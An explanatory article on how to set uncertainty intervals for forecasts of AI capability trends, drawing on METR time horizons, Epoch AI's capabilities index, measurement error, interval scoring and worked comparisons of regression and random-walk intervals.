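# Uncertainty intervals for forecasts of AI progress: constant or adaptive width

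## What an interval around an AI trend claims

Forecasts of AI progress usually begin with a series of past measurements, such as the best score on a test in each month. The forecaster fits a trend to the series and extends it past the last point. Because outcomes rarely match the trend exactly, the forecaster also gives a range around it, called an uncertainty interval. A 90% interval for next summer's best score should have a 90% chance of containing that score.

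Forecasters can set the width of an interval in several ways. A constant-width interval keeps the same width on the scale of the fit, regardless of recent errors. A horizon-growing interval widens by a fixed rule with the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast looks. An adaptive interval widens or narrows with recent errors or with estimated volatility, the standard deviation of the unpredictable part of a series' changes. With thousands of past forecasts, forecasters could test each design and keep the best, but AI forecasters have far fewer. For example, the current trend in one prominent capability index is based on thirteen models.

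### Four kinds of series and their scales

Benchmark scores are the most familiar series. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Since no model can score above 100%, a straight line through rising scores eventually predicts impossible values. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) therefore relates scores to release dates with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A sigmoid becomes a straight line after a logit transform, which replaces a score p, written as a fraction, with ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. The logit is infinite at 0% and 100%, so *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones, clips scores to just inside that range before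 transforming them. For one benchmark whose scores can exceed 1, Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling at 1.67, an estimate of the best achievable result.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR infers it from the model's successes and failures on tasks that people have timed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a time horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. On an ordinary axis, the early models would all appear to sit at zero. The paper instead fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which assumes a constant doubling time, and estimates that doubling time at 207 days.

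Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, also grows by multiplication, and forecasters put it on a log scale for the same reason. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is a steady increase of 0.7 a year on a base-10 log scale.

The fourth series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who modelled the score of model m on benchmark b as

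score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b a slope that belongs to the benchmark. The sigmoid takes care of the ceiling, so C_m has none. The best models' capability turned out to rise roughly in a straight line over time, although the fit uses no dates. The ECI therefore needs no further transform. Its zero and its unit are arbitrary, since shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves the fit as good as before. In Epoch AI's version Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which gives a reader some feel for a width: five points is a quarter of the distance between those two models.

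Whether an interval has constant width depends on the scale. An interval of m ± w on the natural-log scale runs from e^m divided by e^w to e^m multiplied by e^w on the raw scale, so a constant width in logs is a constant factor in hours or operations. With a factor of two, a forecast of 1 hour has an interval from 30 minutes to 2 hours, and a forecast of 16 hours has one from 8 to 32 hours. The raw width grows from 1.5 hours to 24, even though the forecaster's uncertainty about the trend has not changed. Near a ceiling, an interval of constant width on the logit scale gets narrower on the raw scale. An interval of ±1 on the logit scale covers 27% to 73% around a forecast of 50%, but only 87% to 98% around a forecast of 95%.

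An interval of constant width on the ECI spans a constant number of points, which is roughly equivalent to a constant factor in METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises about linearly with their capability estimate, with a coefficient of 3.69. Ignoring errors in the conversion, an interval of ±0.2 in their capability units therefore corresponds to a factor of about 2.1 in either direction in time horizon.

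### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval is a range for an estimated quantity, such as a growth rate or a model's current score. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation, so it has to allow for both the uncertainty in the estimate and the scatter of individual outcomes around the trend.

More data narrows a confidence interval. Using notable models from 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Using only the models since February 2022, it estimated 4.4-fold growth, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. The two estimates are close, but over two years compute would grow about 2-fold at the low end of the second interval and about 139-fold at the high end.

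Future observations will scatter around a trend line however well we know its slope, and the ECI shows how much this can matter. Most trends of this kind include only record-setting models. By default, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) counts a model only if it scored strictly higher than every earlier release. Thirteen reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) set such records between September 2024 and June 2026, and Epoch AI fits one straight line to them, with a slope of 14 points a year. An ordinary least-squares fit to their central scores gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 15 points a year, so the slope is well estimated, at least if we take the scores at face value.

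The fitted line reaches 165.6 on 10 September 2026, three months after the last of the thirteen. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record on that date runs from 162.2 to 171.2, which is nine points, or more than seven months of progress at the fitted rate. Uncertainty in the slope accounts for only a small part of that width. A fitted line pivots about the middle of its data, here September 2025, so an error of one point a year in the slope moves the forecast for September 2026 by about one point. Most of the width comes from models that score above or below the line and from error in the scores.

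Epoch AI computes both ranges from 500 resampled versions of the index. It refits the line to each version and takes the middle 90% of the 500 slopes as the interval for the growth rate. For the prediction interval, it also adds the scatter of models around the line to each refit, using a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal curve and suits small samples. The resulting prediction interval is approximate. Its lower end on 10 September 2026 is still slightly below the standing record of 162.48, though a new record cannot score less than the old one.

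Forecasters do not always make clear which kind of range they are publishing. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a time horizon of one month of work (167 hours) and gave an 80% confidence interval about two years wide around mid-2029. They calculated it by perturbing the tasks, the runs, the choice of models and the fitting method. They warned that the interval leaves out future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real work, and they attributed most of their uncertainty to these two sources.

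Ho and colleagues projected a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The upper end is about 11.5 times the lower. Over three years, their confidence interval for the slope, 0.45 to 0.67 capability units a year, produces almost the same ratio by itself, so the time-horizon range probably includes little or no allowance for the scatter of individual models around the trend. Neither range should serve as a prediction interval at its stated level.

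### Coverage, width and the interval score

Once outcomes are known, a forecaster can check coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. A forecaster who allows a share α of misses should reach a coverage of 1 − α, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1. Marginal coverage is the average over all forecasts, and local coverage is the average over a short period. Someone who issues four forecasts a year for ten years and misses four times has a marginal coverage of 90%, but if all four misses fell in one turbulent year, local coverage in that year was zero. That may well have been the year when people most needed the forecasts. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that set interval widths from the ranked errors of earlier forecasts, guarantees only marginal coverage in its basic form. The guarantee also requires the observations to be exchangeable, which means that reordering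 them doesn't change their joint probability.

Coverage doesn't measure width, and a forecaster can reach any coverage with a wide enough interval. Narrower intervals are better at equal coverage, though even coverage and width together can mislead. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. One doctor tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Another tells a random three quarters of them "0 to 5 years" and tells the rest that they will recover at once. Both doctors reach 60% coverage, the second because 0.75 × 80% is 60%. A quarter of the second doctor's intervals are worthless, yet the average length of all of them is 3.75 years, shorter than the first doctor's 4.

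The interval score puts width and misses into one number. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it as

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval),

where the second term is zero if y lies inside. Lower scores are better. The factor 2/α looks odd but has a reason. Raising the upper end by a small amount d adds d to the width. It also saves (2/α) × d whenever the outcome lies above the interval. Cost and saving balance when the probability of an outcome above the interval is α/2, and the same holds at the lower end, so the best expected score goes to the forecaster who leaves 5% on each side of a 90% interval. The score is thus proper, in the sense that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define: nobody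 can expect to gain by reporting something other than their actual belief.

A narrow 90% interval for an ECI record might run from 164 to 168, and a wide one from 161 to 171. For either interval, each point by which the record falls outside adds a penalty of 2/0.1 = 20.

| Outcome | Narrow (164 to 168) | Wide (161 to 171) |
|---|---|---|
| 167 | 4 | 10 |
| 168.3 | 4 + 20 × 0.3 = 10 | 10 |
| 169 | 4 + 20 × 1 = 24 | 10 |
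| 173 | 4 + 20 × 5 = 104 | 10 + 20 × 2 = 50 |

The penalty for a single miss can outweigh the benefit of a narrow interval over many successful forecasts, but the wide interval does not always score better. If the narrow interval misses every fifth outcome by one point and the wide one never misses, their average scores are 8 and 10, so the narrow interval is better although it covers only 80% of outcomes. If the misses are two points each, the narrow interval's average rises to 12, which is worse than the wide one's. With ten or fifteen AI forecasts to score, the ranking may depend on one or two outcomes.

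Bracher and colleagues use real forecasts to show why coverage cannot replace the score. They compared two statistical models that forecast influenza activity a week ahead during the 2016/2017 season. The models' intervals were about equally wide. At the 80% level, one model covered 88% of outcomes and the other 100%, so the first model's coverage was closer to 80%. But the first model scored worse, 0.35 against 0.25 percentage points on a version of the score that averages over several levels, because it received larger penalties for its misses.

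### Three ways in which a width can vary

People who say that an interval's width "should not be constant" can mean quite different things. The term heteroskedasticity means that the error variance differs between observations or periods, and using it does not make clear which meaning they intend.

An interval can widen with the forecast horizon. Epoch AI's prediction interval for the ECI is about 6 points wide in the middle of the fitted data, 8 points at the last record in June 2026 and 10 points on 1 January 2027. Anyone could compute this widening on the day of the forecast, and for a given overall scatter, it would be the same whether the preceding year was calm or volatile.

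An interval's width can also depend on recent volatility. The width of Epoch AI's interval does not, because each refit uses a single estimate of the scatter around the line, in which a large error in 2024 counts as much as one in 2026. An adaptive interval would give recent errors more weight, so two forecasts with the same horizon could have different widths.

Finally, widths can differ because some data points are measured less precisely than others. OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash came out within a week of each other in December 2024. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the ECI score is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 12.6 points wide for the Gemini model. The releases were too close together for a change in how steadily AI was progressing to explain the difference, so it must come from the measurements.

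Poor measurement is easy to mistake for volatility, particularly when the newest points are the worst measured. In a later post for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors says the error is usually about a factor of two in each direction and is worse for recent models, because the test suite is running out of tasks they fail. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A method that widens its intervals after large recent errors would respond to this noise just as it would to a real change in the pace of progress.

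The choice between constant and adaptive widths depends on whether volatility changes over time and whether forecasters can detect the change. Large errors may come in clusters, in which case an interval calibrated on quiet years will be overconfident in a turbulent one. A forecaster who widens the interval after the first large errors may avoid some of the later misses. But a dozen data points provide very little evidence about whether volatility has changed, so an adaptive rule may mostly follow noise. A lucky run of small errors would make its intervals too narrow, and one odd model would make them too wide. A constant width is less exposed to this problem because it is estimated from all the errors.

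## Measurement error in each data point

METR's time horizons are a good case for studying measurement error because METR has published its method in detail, along with an analysis of what can go wrong.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. If people have completed a task under timed conditions, METR takes the geometric mean of their times as its length, and otherwise a researcher estimates the length. Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results:

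p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where p is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, σ is the sigmoid, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. At t = h the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For any other success rate p, the time horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

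Tasks in the same family are similar, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap, which simulates collecting new data by resampling the existing data. METR draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each chosen task in the same way, and refits the curve. METR repeats this many times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons. It shows roughly how much the estimate might have changed if METR had built its suite from other, similar tasks.

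### What the published intervals leave out

In March 2026 METR published estimates of how much each source of error matters.

| Source of error | Effect on recent models' 50% time horizons | In the published intervals? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | Often a factor of 2 in each direction | Yes |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | No |
| Leaving out the public tasks | Usually within 5 to 10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Only as part of the choice of tasks |
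| Noise in human task times | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly anywhere from 0 to 60% | No |
| Regularization error, since corrected | Up to 20% lower | No |

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest of these sources of error. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when the public tasks, about 15% of the total, are removed. Almost all of the drop comes from a few problems in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every one. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result simply reflects how much a few tasks can matter.

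The shape of the curve matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve predicts almost no such failures unless its slope is shallow, so a few of them flatten the fitted curve and move the 50% point toward longer tasks. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

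METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, which gave 50% time horizons for Opus 4.6 that varied by a factor of about 1.5. METR then compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

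All these fits treat human time as the measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Where the relationship is flat, a small error in a model's estimated ability also produces a large error in its estimated time horizon.

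The human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. Long tasks are affected most. When METR (2026) released the current version of the suite in January, people had timed only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In noisy data the largest values are more likely to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than labeled.

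To correct for this, METR added simulated noise to the task lengths, recorded how the time horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a data set without noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the time horizon.

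METR's choice to leave out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that including them raises time horizons by 28 to 47%. METR researcher David Rein said in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that using them well would take more people per task. Carrying the uncertainty in human times through the calculation widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but an error common to all the times could have a much larger effect. If METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from each other, all time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

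That possibility gives some support to Witkin's objection in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. Still, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for it.

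The regularization error made growth look faster than it was. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the 50% time horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. The bootstrap could not reveal the mistake because METR ran every resampled data set through the same fit. The intervals also don't account for the choice of how to treat cheating, and METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on that choice.

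METR concludes that reasonable alternatives mostly lower recent estimates but keep them inside the published intervals. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. When METR uses only private tasks and also corrects for noisy human times, its estimates for the model fall between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, just above the interval's lower bound.

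### Wider intervals near the end of the suite

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model mostly fails, and it has few of these for the strongest models. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope β of about 0.6, at which the model would still complete about 37% of 30-hour tasks. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so METR has no data on the curve beyond that length.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
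|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | 3.3 |
| o3 | 121 min | 74 to 201 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117 to 480 min | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170 to 729 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6.5 |

The first five rows are METR's figures from January 2026, before it corrected the regularization error. The intervals are narrowest in the middle of the suite. GPT-4's wide interval fits Fithian's finding, since the model's time horizon lies where difficulty hardly changes with human time. The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but that doesn't make it a better measurement. Its upper end lies far beyond the longest task, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its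 page of current estimates, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

These differences in width don't measure the volatility of progress. METR has measured Claude Opus 4.5 with two versions of the suite that differed only in their supply of long tasks. The upper end of the interval was 4.4 times the estimate with the older version, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and 2.3 times the estimate with the newer one, which has 31.

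The intervals for the strongest models may well narrow again. METR revised its measurements in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

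### Telling two models apart

Some critics say intervals this wide make METR's measurements useless for comparing models. The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, overlap for most of their length. Lee points out that the estimate for Opus 4.6 is twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI released only two months earlier. He concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact.

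Researchers at METR reply that most of the error comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for every model. If the suite happens to be too hard, all the time horizons come out too low, and the error largely cancels in a comparison. In symbols, if two models' log time horizons have standard errors s₁ and s₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the variance of the difference is

s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂.

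Suppose the 95% interval for each model's time horizon extends a factor of 2 in either direction. If the errors for two models are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of their time horizons extends a factor of 2.7 in either direction. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that factor is only 1.55, so a model with twice the time horizon of another is clearly ahead even though their separate intervals overlap.

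The reply is right in principle, but METR's published intervals can't show how much of the error cancels, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. To find out, METR would have to fit both models to the same resampled tasks. In the post that put the usual error at a factor of two, the METR author says only that the error in comparisons is "a bit smaller", and sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Less of the error also cancels at the top of the range. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were tested on the same suite, but a few RE-Bench tasks account for much of the gap between them, and the gap would have been smaller without those tasks.

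### Benchmark scores and the ECI

The error in an ordinary benchmark score is easier to calculate. If a model has probability p of passing each of n independent tasks, the binomial standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The standard error is √(0.593 × 0.407/122), or 4.4 points, so a 95% interval extends about 9 points either way. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher. If the two errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 6.2 points, and a 95% interval for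 the improvement would run from about −7 to +17 points.

This calculation overstates the error in two ways. The benchmark gives partial credit, and partial scores vary less than passes and fails with the same average. The two models also took the same 122 tasks, so only the tasks on which they differ add to the uncertainty. Suppose the benchmark were pass or fail, and the new model passed 12 tasks that the old one failed but failed 6 that the old one passed. Its lead would be 4.9 points with a standard error of 3.4, and a 95% interval would include zero. If it instead passed 6 tasks that the old one failed and lost none, the lead would be the same, but the standard error would fall to 2.0 and the interval would exclude zero. The headline scores don't distinguish these cases, so a reader needs the task-by-task results.

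How much of the binomial error is relevant also depends on what is being forecast. Binomial error includes chance in which tasks were chosen for the benchmark, which matters when forecasting ability at that kind of work. A forecast of the next score on the same 122 tasks only needs to account for variation between repeated runs.

As a score approaches the benchmark's ceiling, its standard error shrinks on the percentage scale but grows on the logit scale. With 122 tasks, the standard error is 4.5 points at a score of 50% and 2.0 points at 95%. On the logit scale it is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of tasks and p is the score, which gives 0.18 at 50% and 0.42 at 95%. The least reliable points in a trend fitted on the logit scale are therefore those near the ceiling, much like METR's time horizons near the end of the task suite.

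The ECI partly avoids this problem by combining benchmarks of different difficulty, but each benchmark helps only with models near its own level. In the ECI's formula, a small error e in a benchmark score p changes the capability estimate by about e/(αp(1 − p)), where α is the benchmark's slope. A three-point error therefore changes the estimate about five times as much when the score is 95% as when it is 50%. Intervals are wider for models with few results, or with scores that are nearly all very high or very low, than for models with many results on benchmarks of suitable difficulty. This probably explains why the early Gemini 2.0 Flash has an interval more than four times as wide as o1's.

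ECI errors are also correlated between models. If Epoch AI's fit overestimates a benchmark's difficulty, every model that did well on it gets too high a score.

### Using known errors in a trend fit

Ordinary regression gives every point the same influence. Weighted regression gives less to the poorly measured ones, by choosing the line a + bt that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − a − btᵢ)² / (sᵢ² + τ²),

where yᵢ is the measured value for model i, tᵢ its release date, sᵢ the standard error of the measurement and τ the standard deviation of models' true values around the trend. The term τ² is needed because even a perfectly measured model may lie off the line. The 90% intervals for o1 and the Gemini model imply standard errors of about 0.85 and 3.8 ECI points. Without τ, o1 would count about 20 times as much as the Gemini model. If τ is 1.5 points, it counts between five and six times as much.

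A prediction interval for a future model's published score must allow for the error in measuring that score, but an interval for the model's true capability can leave that error out. If the forecaster expects the next model to be harder to measure, the interval for its score should be wider, even if progress is as steady as before.

A state-space model makes the same separation step by step. One equation describes how true capability moves from one date to the next, and another describes each measurement as the true value plus an error of known size. When a new score arrives, the estimate moves from the forecast towards the score by the fraction

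K = P/(P + s²),

where P is the variance of the forecast of true capability and s the standard error of the new score. Suppose the forecast has a standard deviation of 2 points and the score comes in 5 points above it. If the score is as precise as o1's, K is 0.85 and the estimate rises by 4.2 points. If it is as imprecise as the Gemini model's, K is 0.21 and the estimate rises by 1.1 points. A surprise from a poorly measured model therefore has little effect on the forecast.

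Both methods, in their simplest form, assume that errors are independent from one model to the next. Suppose ten models each have an interval of a factor of 2 in either direction, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. A forecaster who treated the errors as independent would put the uncertainty in the ten models' average level at a factor of about 1.25. The correct factor is about 1.9, because averaging doesn't reduce an error that all ten share. Assuming independence can instead overstate the uncertainty in the slope, since an error that raises all ten points equally doesn't affect the slope.

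However, the shared error is rarely the same size for all models. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over two years, time horizons would grow about 21-fold at the old rate and about 48-fold at the new one. The new doubling time was barely inside the old 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, even though the two suites share many tasks.

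Shared errors also put consecutive points on the same side of the trend. Estimates for models released within a few months of each other depend on the same few long tasks, so if METR has overestimated the lengths of those tasks, several models in a row will appear to be above the trend. To include shared errors in the forecast, the forecaster can resample the tasks once, estimate every model from that sample and refit the trend, then repeat this many times. Epoch AI's resampling of the ECI is similar. Resampling can't correct a bias that affects the whole suite, so a forecaster who suspects one has to widen the interval by judgement.

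## Trend lines and random walks: intervals that do not react to volatility

When a model lands above or below the trend for reasons other than measurement error, the forecaster has to decide whether the deviation will last. If a record comes in five points above the trend line, a regression on time assumes that later records will fall back to the line, while a random walk assumes that progress will continue from the higher level. For the ECI, the two methods give intervals of about the same width six months ahead, but two years ahead the random walk's interval is 1.8 times as wide.

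### A half-yearly ECI series

The worked example uses the best ECI score among models released by the end of each April and October. The scores come from an Epoch AI table with data to June 2026. Epoch AI re-estimates all scores when it adds models and benchmarks, so these scores differ slightly from those in its other publications.

| End of | Best score | Model | Change over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
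| April 2023 | 125.8 | GPT-4 | |
| October 2023 | 125.8 | GPT-4 | 0.0 |
| April 2024 | 127.6 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.8 |
| October 2024 | 136.6 | o1-mini | 9.0 |
| April 2025 | 147.1 | o3 | 10.5 |
| October 2025 | 150.5 | GPT-5 Pro | 3.4 |
| April 2026 | 161.3 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10.8 |

Records arrive at irregular intervals. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, while the 17 models that have led since held the top place for a median of about seven weeks. Sampling every six months gives the equal time steps that a simple random walk needs, but it discards most of the records.

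### A flat band around the trend line

Number the dates t = 1 to 7 and suppose that

y_t = a + bt + e_t,

where y_t is the score and the errors e_t are independent, normally distributed and have the same standard deviation σ. Least squares gives a slope b of 6.26 points per half-year and puts the line at 139.2 in October 2024, the middle of the data. The scores lie up to 5.4 points away from the line.

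The usual estimate of σ is the residual standard deviation

s = √(Σ(y_t − ŷ_t)²/(n − 2)),

where ŷ_t is the height of the fitted line and n the number of points. The divisor is n − 2 because least squares chooses two numbers, a and b, to bring the line as close to the data as possible, so the residuals are smaller on average than the true errors. For the ECI series s is √(80.2/5), or 4.0 points.

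The simplest interval is a flat band, the fitted line ± q × s. If we knew σ exactly, a 90% band would use q = 1.645, from the normal distribution. Seven data points give only a rough estimate of σ, so we take q from the Student t distribution instead. With n − 2 = 5 degrees of freedom, q is 2.015, and the band extends 8.1 points on either side of the line at every forecast horizon.

### The regression prediction interval

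A flat band would be right if the forecaster knew the true line. In fact the fitted line has an error of its own, which adds to the scatter of the new observation. The height of the line at the centre of the data, t̄, has variance σ²/n. The slope has variance σ²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)², and an error in the slope moves the forecast in proportion to its distance from the centre. These two errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the scatter of the new observation, so the variances add up, and the half-width for a forecast at date t₀ is

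q × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²).

The flat band includes only the 1 under the root, which represents the scatter of the new observation. For the ECI series, t̄ is 4 and Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² is 28. October 2026 is four steps from the centre, so the root is √(1 + 0.14 + 0.57) = 1.31 and the half-width is 10.6 points. April 2028 is seven steps from the centre, so the root is √(1 + 0.14 + 1.75) = 1.70 and the half-width is 13.7 points.

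If the model is right, the nominal 90% flat band covers only about 82% of outcomes one step ahead and 71% four steps ahead. With more data, the two terms for uncertainty in the fitted line shrink, and the regression interval approaches the flat band.

The regression interval for October 2026 is 21 points wide, more than twice as wide as Epoch AI's interval for September 2026. Epoch AI fits its line to the records since September 2024, which lie closer to a straight line than a series that includes the slow year after GPT-4.

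### A random walk with drift

A random walk with drift describes each score as the previous score plus a typical gain and a shock:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t.

The drift μ is the average gain per step. The shocks n_t are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and their standard deviation K is the volatility of the series. Each new score starts from the last one, so a shock never fades. After τ steps the score is

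y_{t+τ} = y_t + μτ + (the sum of τ shocks).

The forecast is y_t + μ̂τ, where the estimated drift μ̂ is the average of the last m changes. The scores in between cancel out, so μ̂ equals (y_t − y_{t−m})/m and depends only on the first and last scores.

The forecast error has two parts. One is τ(μ − μ̂), the error in the drift multiplied by the number of steps. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, so this part has variance K²τ²/m. The other is the sum of the future shocks, with variance K²τ. Past and future shocks are independent, so the expected squared error is K²(τ + τ²/m), and the half-width of the interval is

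q × K̂ × √(τ + τ²/m),

where K̂ is the standard deviation of the past changes, calculated with the divisor m − 1, and q comes from a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

The ECI series has six changes, with an average of 5.92 points and a standard deviation of 4.75. There are again five degrees of freedom, so q is 2.015. The half-width is 2.015 × 4.75 × √(1 + 1/6), or 10.3 points, one step ahead and 2.015 × 4.75 × √(4 + 16/6), or 24.7 points, four steps ahead.

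| End of | Flat band | Regression | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 164.3 ± 8.1 | 164.3 ± 10.6 | 167.2 ± 10.3 |
| April 2027 | 170.6 ± 8.1 | 170.6 ± 11.5 | 173.1 ± 15.6 |
| October 2027 | 176.8 ± 8.1 | 176.8 ± 12.6 | 179.1 ± 20.3 |
| April 2028 | 183.1 ± 8.1 | 183.1 ± 13.7 | 185.0 ± 24.7 |

The random walk's central forecasts are slightly higher because they start from the latest score, which lies 3.3 points above the regression line. But the two methods differ mainly in the width of their intervals. For April 2028 the random walk gives a range from 160 to 210. The lower end would mean no progress in two years, and the upper end progress at about twice the average rate since 2023.

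Several of these intervals extend below the standing record of 161.3. A forecaster can cut them off at that value without losing any coverage.

None of these widths depends on whether the large surprises came early or late. Reordering the six changes would not alter their average or standard deviation, so the random walk would give exactly the same intervals.

### What happens if the assumption is wrong

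Suppose shocks do last but the forecaster uses regression. The fitted line partly follows the random walk, so the residuals look smaller than the shocks that produced them. With seven points, s² averages 0.6K². Four steps ahead, the regression's error has a standard deviation of 2.8K, while the half-width of its 90% interval is typically about 2.7K or less. That is much too narrow, because a 90% interval needs a half-width of at least 1.6 standard deviations.

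The opposite mistake is to use a random walk when scores scatter independently around a line. This makes intervals too wide, because the random walk treats every temporary deviation as permanent. Its half-width four steps ahead would be about 8σ, when 3.4σ would cover 90% of the random walk's errors. Its central forecast would also be somewhat worse than the regression's, because it starts from a single score and carries forward whatever was unusual about that score.

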